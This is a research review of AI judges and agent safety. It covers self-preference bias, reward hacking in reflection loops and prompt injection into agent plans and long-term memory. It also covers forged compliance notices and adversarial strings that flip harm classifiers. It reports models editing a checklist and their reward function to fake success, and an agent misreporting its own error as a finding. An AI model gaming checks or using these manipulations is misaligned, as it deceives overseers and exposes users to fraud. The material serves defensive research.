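*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of people or other models. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which a judge rates the same output differently depending on where it appears. A judge that compares different outputs may prefer its own because they are better. A fresh context may not remove self-preference, since the judge may like the same phrasing or make the same mistake wherever it reads the text.

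Current models have shown self-preference on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet models preferred their own output to better human work. Similarly, in the 2024 study *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, three judges compared news summaries and showed the strongest self-preference when the alternative was human-written.

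A judge that chooses the worse output may be bad at the task rather than biased towards itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the Epoch tests, in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget. As a result, 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It might have made the same mistake when reviewing somebody else's experiment.

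Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They took questions that a judge $J$ had answered worse than a reference model $R$, and measured how often $J$ voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced $J$'s answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, $K$. For each question, the preference that remains is

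$$\Delta = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}},$$

where $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that $J$ votes for its own answer over $R$'s, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability that it votes for $K$'s answer over $R$'s. A judge that is merely guessing will pick either bad answer about as often, which makes the difference close to zero.

The control removed most of the apparent bias. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty about the answer accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On a reading-comprehension test, a small Qwen model gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of winning, 6.5 percentage points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers.

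On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the remainder was at or slightly below zero for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models but rose to 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points as the models got larger. This fits *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026). According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), their study of 20 models found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. These results do not establish that larger models give more weight to authorship. The control by Roytburg and colleagues matches answers on whether they lose to the reference, but a stronger model's losing answers may still be more convincing, especially to a judge that reasons in the same way.

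### Results from newer models

Later studies examine self-preference and authorship labels in newer models but do not repeat the comparison between a fresh context and the model's own turn. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, mostly from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove differences in writing style, each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 with authorship hidden.

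Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. But some models' selections were popular with nearly every judge, and some judges were more generous than others. When the analysis allowed for both and left out two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores, the estimated self-preference was only 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). Each model did have recognisable tastes in story elements, since a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Those tastes were evidently not enough to produce self-preference here.

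Chae and colleagues found that judges scored a selection an average of 0.43 points higher when told it was their own than when told it was another model's, whether or not the label was true. Most judges raised scores for "own" work and lowered them for "other" work, but GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" work. In a smaller test on research proposals, the "own" label added about 0.2 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

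This result conflicts less than it seems to with the finding by Khullar and colleagues that stated authorship has little effect. They treated differences of up to about 5% as minor, and the effects here were about 7% of the scale's range for story selections and about 2% for proposals. Story selection is also much more subjective than code security, so a label can influence the score more. Both studies suggest that developers should avoid telling a reviewer that it is reading its own draft, but neither shows that hiding the author's name is sufficient.

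*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how medical AI judges ranked their own answers with how a panel of outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge was more favourable to its own answers than the panel was. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced this gap by about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from another model in their own family by about as much as their own, which suggests that the effect comes more from shared preferences than from the model's name. Because the study used the panel as its standard, it shows that the judges and the panel disagreed, but not which of them was right.

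The role of recognition is also unsettled. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges guessed whether they had written each output, and their self-preference was stronger for the outputs they recognised, especially on programming problems. The study also tested whether judges just favour text with low perplexity, which is text they can easily predict, but the preference remained when it compared only the most predictable programs. Still, recognition and preference could have a common cause, because a model's most typical outputs are both easier for it to recognise and more likely to match what it rates as a good answer.

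### Feedback loops within a conversation

A lenient verdict lets one bad output through. When a model revises its work in response to the verdict, the output can also change to suit the judge's errors. This is called *in-context reward hacking* because it happens within the model's input, without any change to its weights.

The essay-editing experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which the judge's scores rose while human-judged quality stalled and then fell, also tested how this gap depended on the history each role saw. GPT-3.5 played both author and judge, and each role saw either one or three earlier rounds, giving four combinations for each of 23 essays. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more when both saw three. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, even though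 one role had more history than in the one-round case. This suggests that whether the roles see the same history matters more than how long it is, but with only 23 essays in each combination, the experiment could have missed a modest gap.

The inflation also depended on the criterion being scored. Human graders agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they saw improvement in depth, detail and style stall after the first round or reverse in later ones. Pan and colleagues suspect that a model misreads a vague criterion in the same way as author and as judge, so it writes what it will wrongly reward. Using a judge from another company might prevent this, but only if that judge misreads the criterion differently.

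McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied a loop in which the task environment, rather than the model itself, scored each attempt. The model attempted a task, saw its reward and, if the reward was too low, wrote a reflection on how to do better before trying again. In one task, the model had to report on a checklist of unfinished research work. It could get a high reward only by editing the checklist to make the work look complete.

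GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 independent attempts. With reflection, it did so in 2% of 512 sequences of attempts, or about ten of them. Among the other models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%. Repeated attempts alone explain little of this increase. GPT-4o edited the checklist in 0.2% of single attempts, so the chance of at least one edit in ten independent attempts would be only about 2%. Reflection made the attempts depend on one another, because the model could see which approach had failed and plan a different one.

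Models could not earn a high reward honestly on these tasks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often they would cheat when they could. The models are also old, and the o1 results come from only 32 sequences each. Still, the experiment shows that models can use reflection to find a flaw in the reward that they almost never find through ordinary sampling. In a small follow-up, McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on its successful attempts at a series of such tasks. In two of the three training runs that used reflection to help generate the examples, the model later edited its own reward function in rare cases. It never did so in the runs without reflection, but two of those ended early because the model had produced too few successful examples to continue.

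## Experiments that plant text in an agent's reflection loop

The reflection loops that McKee-Reid and colleagues studied went wrong without an outside attacker. Wang's experiment added an attacker, and attack success fell from 48.3% to 10.8% once warnings halted the agent.

### A switch that makes warnings count

The agents worked on 50 tasks such as handling email, managing files and looking after personal finances. Each task had a harmful goal, most often data theft. The agent drafted a plan, and the software inserted the attacker's step. The same model then critiqued the plan and wrote a new one, and the software put the step back in. With the halting switch off, the system logged any safety warning and carried on, but with it on, the first warning ended the run. Wang changed nothing else, so the difference in attack success comes from enforcing the warnings.

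The pooled figures include open-weight models. Wang also ran five closed models, which are available only through their developers' services: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Grok-4, Grok-4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks on them succeeded in 26% to 58% of runs with the switch off, and in 0% to 2% with it on. The attacks differed in how the planted text presented the harmful step, with 110 to 120 runs behind each figure:

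| What the planted text did | Success, halting off | Success, halting on |
|---|---|---|
| Justified the step as necessary | 72.4% | 0.0% |
| Claimed the step was within the agent's authority | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| Passed the step off as routine error handling | 65.8% | 1.7% |
| Tied the step to details of the task | 37.8% | 0.9% |
| Replaced the goal of the task | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Arrived in a tool result instead of the plan | 1.8% | 0.9% |

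Wang designed the planted justifications to persuade the reviewer, but there is little sign that they did. No attack succeeded in the 118 runs with halting on, so the reviewer must have warned about nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have worked. With halting off, agents went ahead with plans that their own reviews had flagged. For these models and wordings, the weakness was that agents were not made to stop after a warning, rather than that the reviewer judged badly.

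It is less clear how far this carries over to other agent software. Wang also measured attack success in ReAct, in Tree of Thoughts (which drafts several candidate plans and keeps the best), and in AutoGen and LangChain, two toolkits for building agents. With halting off, it ranged from 50% to 83%. Of these four, Wang tested halting only on AutoGen and LangChain, using simulations of their loops rather than the toolkits themselves. Success fell from 74% to 24% in one and from 83% to 31% in the other. Some attacks may have still worked partly because one of the three models in those runs was Grok-4, whose verdicts also caused trouble elsewhere.

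### Who can write to the plan

The experiment's main limit is that the attacker can write to the plan, which the sender of a forged invoice cannot do directly. The last row of the table, where the attacker's text is in tool results, is closer to the sender's position. These attacks succeeded in only 2 of 110 runs with halting off, so halting had almost nothing to prevent. The success rate was higher, at 12.3%, on tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that read untrusted text. Both figures come from four fixed templates, and a sender who tailored the text to the firm might succeed more often.

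Wang tracked 217 runs over ten rounds of review, and no plan ever settled into a clean state. The software reinserted the harmful step after every revision, so the agent had no chance to remove it for good. This undermines another of Wang's conclusions, that repeated reflection gets stuck around a harmful step.

Some attackers can write to an agent's plan, though. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) point out that agents may store their plans and histories in poorly protected files on the user's device, with an outside cloud service, or where a malicious browser extension can reach them. They planted steps in the stored context of two web-browsing agents and found them up to three times as successful as comparable prompt injections. One of the agents, Agent-E, whose planner compares progress with the plan, usually rejected steps unrelated to the user's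 request. Steps that seemed to follow from the request got through more often.

Patlan and colleagues had also told the agents to treat web content as data. This stopped most simple injections from web pages but did not protect the plan, probably because the agent treats the plan as its own output, and models can be less critical of text that appears in their own turn. Wang's high success rates are therefore most relevant to a firm whose attacker already has access to the agent's storage. The results for tool outputs are a better guide for a firm worried about forged emails.

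### Unreadable verdicts and unreliable reviewers

Halting worked less well on some tasks than on others. When Wang expanded the test from 50 tasks to 200, attacks on Grok-4.3 succeeded 31.7% of the time with the switch on, up from zero. Attacks on Grok-4 succeeded 0.9% of the time on the original tasks and 47.3% on AgentDojo's. Wang attributes both results to the reviewer hedging or departing from the expected format, so that the software could not parse its verdict and the switch had no warning to act on.

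The evidence for this is indirect. The log contains no halt signal in 87% of Grok-4's AgentDojo runs with halting on, compared with 34% on the original tasks. A reviewer that approved the plan would leave the same entry. The reviewers' responses could show which happened, but Wang did not save them in the main experiment.

Wang's remedy was a second, smaller model that reads the critique and decides whether to halt. On ambiguous critiques, keyword rules let 15.0% of attacks through. A 7-billion-parameter model with a suitable prompt let through 2.6%, and training the same model on the task cut this to 0.7%. The critiques in this test were artificial, and for one type of ambiguity the trained model halted every harmless task. A firm could instead halt unless the software finds a clear approval. This would stop payments whose verdicts are unreadable, but would also block more legitimate ones.

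The other remaining problem is that the reviewer can miss the attack. Wang tested ten open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 wordings of a harmful goal for each of 20 tasks, and Wang had the same model review a selection of them. Among the wordings that registered most weakly in the model's internal activity, the share that the review missed ranged from 16% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for R1-Llama-70B, the largest model. Llama-3-8B missed 47% and Gemma-3-27B missed 40%, so larger models were not consistently better reviewers.

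Wang suspects that training on long chains of reasoning makes models better at excusing a bad step than at noticing it. Yet R1-Qwen-32B, which had the same kind of training as the worst reviewer, missed only 22%. Ten models from several families are too few to separate the effects of size and training, but the results do show that a firm should test how well a model reviews before relying on it as a reviewer, whatever its other abilities.

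### Four defences and an adaptive attacker

With halting switched on, Wang compared four ways of reviewing a plan, using GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plan comparison | Halts if the plan differs too much from a clean one, and adds a self-audit | 1.1% |
| Self-audit | The agent's own model reviews the plan | 4.5% |
| Restart | Discards a flagged plan and starts again, up to three times | 5.3% |
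| Cross-vendor audit | Another company's model reviews the plan | 10.3% |

With only 338 runs in total, or about 85 for each defence, the best and second-best defences differ by about three successful attacks. This is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Plan comparison measures how far two plans differ by their Jaccard distance,

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of elements in the two plans. It halts the run when the distance exceeds 0.6. Suppose the elements are whole steps, and a clean payment plan has three: match the invoice, schedule the transfer and file the receipt. Adding a fourth, harmful step gives a distance of $1 - 3/4 = 0.25$, well below the threshold. Changing the account number inside an existing step would not reach it either. The comparison can only catch attacks that disrupt much of the plan, and Wang acknowledges that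 it may fail when the plan changes little. It also needs a clean plan to compare against. The clerk's agent could draft one before opening the email, but that draft would lack the bank details, which are what a thief would want to change.

Cross-vendor audit did poorly only on plans by GPT-5.5, where 33.3% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded against the two Claude models under the same defence. Wang paired GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus and Claude Haiku with GPT-5.5. Opus may have been a weak reviewer, which is a simpler explanation than shared blind spots. It let through 14.8% of attacks on its own plans, while GPT-5.5 and Haiku let through none on theirs. If Opus also reviewed GPT-5.5's plans, its weakness would explain the whole pattern, and the experiment would be evidence against Opus as a reviewer rather than against cross-vendor audit.

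All these tests used fixed attacks. Wang then had a model write up to eight new versions of each attack, and between 55% and 61% evaded the plan comparison, depending on the type. Evasion typically came with the first new version, so the attacker gained little from further attempts. Evading the check did not always achieve the attacker's goal. Attack success was highest against Claude Opus, at 31.2%, and only 2.5% against Claude Haiku. Even so, the 1.1% on fixed attacks poorly predicted how the defence would do against new ones.

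### Planted warnings

In Wang's tests, the switch stopped 4 of 250 harmless runs (1.6%). All four plans contained cautious language, such as a step to verify the user's permission, and the reviewer misclassified it as a sign of danger. Careful payment plans contain many such steps, so a finance department might see more false alarms than Wang did.

An outsider can also cause false alarms on purpose. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted fabricated compliance notices in low-trust text that agents read during legitimate work. Xiao measured the share of 51 task pairs in which the agent completed the clean version but not the version with the notice. Switching from the ordinary prompt to one that put caution first raised this share from 9.8% to 86.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Gemini completed 96%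 of the clean tasks under both prompts, so a test on ordinary work would not have revealed the problem.

These agents decided on their own to stop, with no separate reviewer, but an enforced review has the same weakness. A rival could email the clerk's firm that a supplier is under investigation, and a reviewer that believed this without checking would hold up every payment to that supplier. Xiao told agents to check such claims against official records or the underlying content before stopping. Compared with the caution-first prompt, this raised completion on 15 document tasks from 13% to 100% for Gemini and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. It worked less well on publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. The tests also supplied correct labels for how far to trust each source, which a real firm would have to produce and protect itself.

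### Planted text in saved reasoning

Suppose the firm does spot the forged email and deletes it from the agent's record. The agent may already have reasoned from it, and that reasoning stays in the record. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measured how much this matters. Their defence acts when an agent proposes a sensitive action $Y$, such as sending money. For each part $X$ of the context $C$, it computes

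$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X),$$

which is how much less likely the action becomes when $X$ is missing. If an outside text has more influence on the transfer than the clerk's request does, a second model removes any instructions from that text. The system then replaces the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the text with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again.

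Average attack success was 1.75% when Kim and colleagues cleaned the outside text but left the agent's earlier reasoning in place, and 0.29% when they also masked that reasoning. Both rates are low, but the comparison implies that about five in six of the attacks that survived cleaning depended on the agent's own reasoning. Masking it did not reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. A reviewer in a fresh context could have the same problem if the firm gives it the agent's reasoning along with the plan, because the email may have shaped that reasoning even if the reviewer never sees the email.

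### Planted text in long-term memory

Reasoning usually disappears when a session ends, but many assistants also keep a long-term memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must write the memory, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it. The researchers made 700 pairs, each matching a document, such as a news article, email or piece of code, with a false memory. Of these memories, 500 concerned the user's beliefs, tastes or circumstances, and 200 concerned actions an agent should take. The researchers used the same attack wording throughout, which they had found by automated search.

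Assistants that managed their own memory wrote between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false memories about the user, and between 6.5% (Claude) and 97.0% (GPT-5.4) of those about actions. Rates were lower when a separate program decided what to store. They also depended on the surrounding software, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers ran it with Claude's or Gemini's memory set-up.

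Whether the false memories were retrieved depended mostly on the later request. A model that selected relevant memories returned at least 90% of the false ones for requests on a related topic, but at most 18% for unrelated requests. A simpler method, which returns the five memories most similar to the request, retrieved nearly all the false memories about actions even for unrelated requests.

The overall success rate is the product of the three stages, with each rate conditional on the one before. For GPT-5.5 on related requests for action, it was

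$$0.79 \times 0.987 \times 0.833 \approx 0.65.$$

Among the five models with an overall figure for these requests, the rate ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 66% for Kimi K2.6. Claude's rate was low because false memories rarely got through the first stage. When the researchers placed false memories directly in its context, it acted on 60% of them, so a firm using Claude would still be exposed if one got in another way.

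Pulipaka and colleagues tried four defences that change only the assistant's prompt. The first was a plain warning not to form memories from outside content, and the second was a longer version that an automatic optimiser had refined. The third put markers around outside text, with a strict reminder, and the fourth combined the markers with the plain warning. The researchers tested each against the original attack and against one that they had developed with the defence in place. The table gives the percentage of false memories about the user that three of the models stored, first under the original attack and then under the adapted one:

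| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warning | 94.6, 90.4 | 86.6, 98.8 | 89.4, 96.6 |
| Optimised warning | 1.2, 15.2 | 6.2, 64.6 | 0.4, 25.2 |
| Markers and reminder | 4.6, 4.8 | 4.8, 3.2 | 78.8, 67.4 |
| Markers and plain warning | 1.8, 2.6 | 3.4, 3.0 | 68.2, 56.4 |

The plain warning had almost no effect on these three models, yet it cut the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.6% to zero, so a defence that works on one model may not work on another. The optimised warning appeared most effective against the original attack but lost much of its advantage against the adapted one. The markers remained more effective on GPT-5.5 and Kimi, but the adapted attack was sometimes weaker than the original. The researchers had developed it on a smaller stand-in model, so the figures may be low partly because the attack transferred badly.

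They also tried to detect the attack before the assistant read the document. The best scanning model located the planted text with a score above 0.96 out of 1. They did not systematically test whether users could protect themselves by reviewing or deleting memories.

### Memory design and the origin of a memory

How an agent uses its memory can matter as much as which model it runs. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, that both ran GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Of the stored entries, 17% affected a later session in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. Averaged over the types of attack, both steps succeeded in about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. HERMES stores information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw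 searches its memory only when it decides to.

HERMES also turns completed tasks into reusable procedures, much as Reflexion turns failures into lessons. Attackers got a harmful step into such a procedure in 58% of attempts. Dash and colleagues warn that the agent may then refine the procedure each time it runs, treating every step that causes no error as correct. A transfer to a thief's account causes no error, so refinement could reinforce the step instead of removing it. They describe this as a weakness of the design and did not measure how a poisoned procedure changes over many runs.

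The best of four existing prompt injection detectors caught 68% of the attacks, with false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. A statement that a supplier has changed banks, for example, contains no command. Whether the agent should store it depends on who wrote it, which a detector cannot tell from the wording.

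*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that ties each memory to its origin when the agent writes it, to stop outside text from gaining the authority to trigger consequential actions. In tests on eight models, four published attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time without the defence and in none of 1,152 attempts with it. The agents completed just as many ordinary tasks with the defence as without it. In the study's own scenarios, planted memories worked 51% to 61% of the time without the defence, even after up to eight unrelated sessions. By design, the defence does not prevent a false memory from biasing the agent's answers. If the clerk asked whether the supplier's new bank details were genuine, the agent might wrongly say yes, and the clerk could then approve the payment.

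*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering ten model families, found that other defences that act when the agent writes a memory become much less effective once attackers do more than plant a plainly false entry. Its harder cases include corruption spread over several entries and memories that stay dormant until a particular context triggers them.

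## Tests of model judges against manipulative text

An attack on an agent can fail for many reasons unrelated to its reviewer, so researchers also test judges on their own. They record a judge's verdict on each answer in a fixed set, then add manipulative text to the same answers and see which verdicts change. Since the answers are otherwise unchanged, a different verdict usually means that the added text swayed the judge.

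Verdicts can also change by chance. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave current general-purpose models the same unaltered cases more than once, and the verdicts differed in 4% to 9% of cases. If 5% of such a judge's verdicts change under an attack, the change may be due to chance alone.

The added text may also change which verdict is right. In the same study, one added sentence turned harmful requests into requests for a general explanation of why people do such things. GPT-6 Astra then let through 56% of the requests it had blocked. Li, Huang and colleagues concede that letting them through may not be a mistake, since an explanation of motives does little harm. Tests are easier to interpret when the content that should decide the verdict stays the same word for word.

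### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In a single-answer test, the judge scores one answer and the attacker tries to raise the score. In a pairwise test, the judge picks the better of two answers, so the attacker has to beat a rival answer that they usually can't see. The order of the answers can affect the choice, so testers often run each pair in both orders.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared single-answer and pairwise judging in a study of 15 attacks and 12 judges. When Llama-3.3-70B judged translations, an attack that combined several manipulations succeeded in 97% of single-answer tests but only 3% of pairwise tests. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 100% and 63%. A likely reason for the lower pairwise rates is that the second answer gives the judge something stable to compare with.

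These rates measure slightly different things, though. A single-answer attack counted as a success if the judge's score rose even slightly more than an automatic measure of the answer's quality. An unchanged score also counted if the measured quality fell. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B had a 57% success rate even though the average score fell slightly. A pairwise attack counted as a success if the judge didn't prefer the benchmark's reference answer, which could have happened without an attack. On some tasks, attacks also succeeded more often against pairwise judging. When Mistral-7B judged translations of computer code, the combined attack succeeded in 98% of pairwise tests and 83% of single-answer tests.

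The clerk's firm could have its reviewer compare the agent's payment plan with a second plan. This would help less if both plans drew on the same email, because both might contain the manipulative text.

### Four kinds of manipulation

Al Masoud and colleagues, who reviewed 45 studies, separate attacks that corrupt the judge during training from attacks that manipulate the text it later reads. The second group covers four overlapping kinds of text: instructions addressed to the judge, false claims of quality, irrelevant surface features, and strings found by optimisation.

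*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested five judges on four tasks, with 50 prompts for each combination of judge, task and attack. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. A plain command to give a high score worked 30% of the time on Claude 3 Opus and 67% on Gemma-3-4B. Putting a stream of rare words before the command, as the winner of a public contest had done, made it less effective against all five judges. The most successful attack used an automated search and reached a success rate of 73.8%.

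Those judges are now old, and Li, Huang and colleagues have tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, on harmful requests. Direct commands and made-up excuses got at most 6% of the blocked requests through. The tasks and measures differ too much from those in the earlier tests to credit the whole drop to better models.

The language of the command also matters. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models judge how relevant passages were to search queries, and planted text in eight languages. They counted a false positive when a model rated a passage as more relevant than people had. Commands in English raised GPT-OSS-20B's false-positive rate from 22% to 69%, but with commands in Swahili the rate was 18%. Qwen3-32B was most vulnerable to commands in Russian, which raised its rate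 from 26% to 62%. Testing only in English could therefore understate or overstate the risk, depending on the judge.

**False claims of quality.** The text makes a false claim that would justify a good verdict, such as a forged result from an earlier check. Li, Huang and colleagues found that forged results got at most 9% of harmful requests past the general-purpose judges. When a pair of forgeries was added to phishing emails that a judge had caught, 33% got past GPT-6 Astra and 8% to 11% got past three GLM models. Forged verdicts worked much better than claims of an administrator's approval against Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text.

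Harmful requests often break a clear rule, but forged invoices are more like phishing emails, which are suspicious because of their sender, links and tone taken together. The firm should worry about a sentence in the email claiming that the payment has already passed a fraud check, even if its reviewer ignores direct commands.

Surface features that have no bearing on quality can affect a judge's verdict. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which emojis inserted into words cut one safety judge's detection rate from 71.9% to 3.5%. Vo and colleagues found that planting the search phrase in a passage raised false positives by 3 to 12 percentage points. Larger models are not always harder to manipulate. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), GPT-4o mostly resisted planted search terms, but it was often more vulnerable to planted sentences than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Some judges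 even accept answers with no content, which matters most when they supply the reward in training.

An automated search can optimise an attack string by trying many candidates and keeping those that move the judge's verdict furthest. Al Masoud and colleagues report that one such attack succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on open models, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten attack. Strings found on the small Llama-3-8B also worked 79% of the time on GPT-4, so an attacker may not need access to the judge itself. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) also found that optimised strings worked better in pairwise judging, succeeding over 30% of the time compared with about 5% for handwritten ones.

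Li, Xu and colleagues got weaker results from one well-known optimisation method, which succeeded in 10% to 43% of single-answer tests on translations. They limited the number of search steps to save computing, which may partly explain the low rates.

An attacker can manipulate a judge by changing its instructions, without planting text in the answers. Al Masoud and colleagues describe edits to a scoring rubric that cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while the judge still did well on the benchmark meant to validate it. A fixed test misses this kind of attack if it doesn't cover the subjects the attacker targeted.

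### Judges of harmful output

Much of the published evidence on AI safety depends on model judges. Researchers send a model harmful requests, often disguised to get around its training, and count an attack as successful if a judge labels the response harmful. Some judges are general models given a grading prompt, and others are classifiers trained only to label text.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested one classifier and three small general models as judges of 596 responses from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. *Precision* is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that matched the human label. *Recall* is the share of harmful responses that the judge identified. The third column below is calculated from precision, recall and the number of harmful responses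 (about 270, or 45% of the total).

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate | Verdicts flipped by added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 100% |

The same responses could lead to a published attack success rate of 53% or 3% depending on which model judges them, even when no one has tried to manipulate the judge.

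For the last column, Gao took the harmful responses that each judge had correctly caught and added harmless text around them. The additions were a sentence of refusal, polite chat, an educational framing and a fictional framing. A verdict counted as flipped if at least one addition changed it. The refusal sentence alone flipped between 39% and 88% of the general models' verdicts, even though the full harmful answer followed it directly. A guided search through many such additions did little better against the classifier, flipping 1 verdict in 15 (6.7%).

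Two people then checked 80 of the flipped responses and, after settling five disagreements, agreed that all 80 were still harmful. In two of those disagreements, the refusal sentence had misled one of the people as well.

The general models' flip rates probably overstate the problem for model judges as a whole. All three models are small, and Gao did not tune the grading prompt. The 100% figure comes from only 16 responses. Qwen2.5-3B called 97% of all responses harmless, so even weak manipulation may have been enough to change its verdict on the other 3%.

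The classifier did much worse against an attacker with access to its weights. Gao used them to search for short strings that made a "no" more likely than a "yes". Adding such strings to 30 harmful responses that the classifier had confidently caught flipped its verdict on 21 of them (70%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 86%). The search was short by the usual standards, so a longer one would probably flip more. The classifier's weights are public, so anyone can run this attack. Gao did not test whether the strings also work on other judges.

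Later results suggest that dedicated classifiers do not reliably resist manipulation better than general models, although Gao recommends them. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 600 responses with nine kinds of added text. Among the general models, a refusal sentence with a hypothetical framing flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Among the dedicated classifiers, an educational framing flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "unsafe" verdicts, while no added text changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's. In the phishing test by Li, Huang and colleagues, a false statement that the email was a training example made the older Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught.

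Chance explains few of these flips. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge each altered response three times and took the majority verdict, its flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Taking several verdicts from the same judge therefore offers little protection.

### What this does to published safety scores

A judge's errors can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If a model tends to open its harmful answers with a disclaimer, a judge that treats disclaimers as a sign of safety will undercount those answers. A new defence might then seem to work only because it changes how the answers begin.

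A judge can also wrongly label harmless responses as harmful, and at least one such error becomes more likely when an attack uses many attempts. In one common method, the attacker samples up to 10,000 responses to a request and keeps one that a judge calls harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attacker who samples 10,000 harmless responses is almost certain to find a false success. This resembles reward hacking because the search selects for the judge's errors.

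In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) measured how often such successes are real. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests, all of which an automatic judge had called harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a balanced subset, other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. But the sample excluded obvious refusals and everything else the first judge had called harmless, so the result shows that judges often err on doubtful cases. Their accuracy on all responses would be higher.

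Gao and Schwinn and colleagues both recommend multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false successes. For the classifier in the table this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B it gives about 8%, because the main error there is missed harm. A full correction also divides by recall:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

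Both figures have to come from responses like the ones in the study, because precision depends on how common harmful responses are. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless responses. If only 5% of responses were harmful, the measured attack success rate would be about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would only lower it to 17%.

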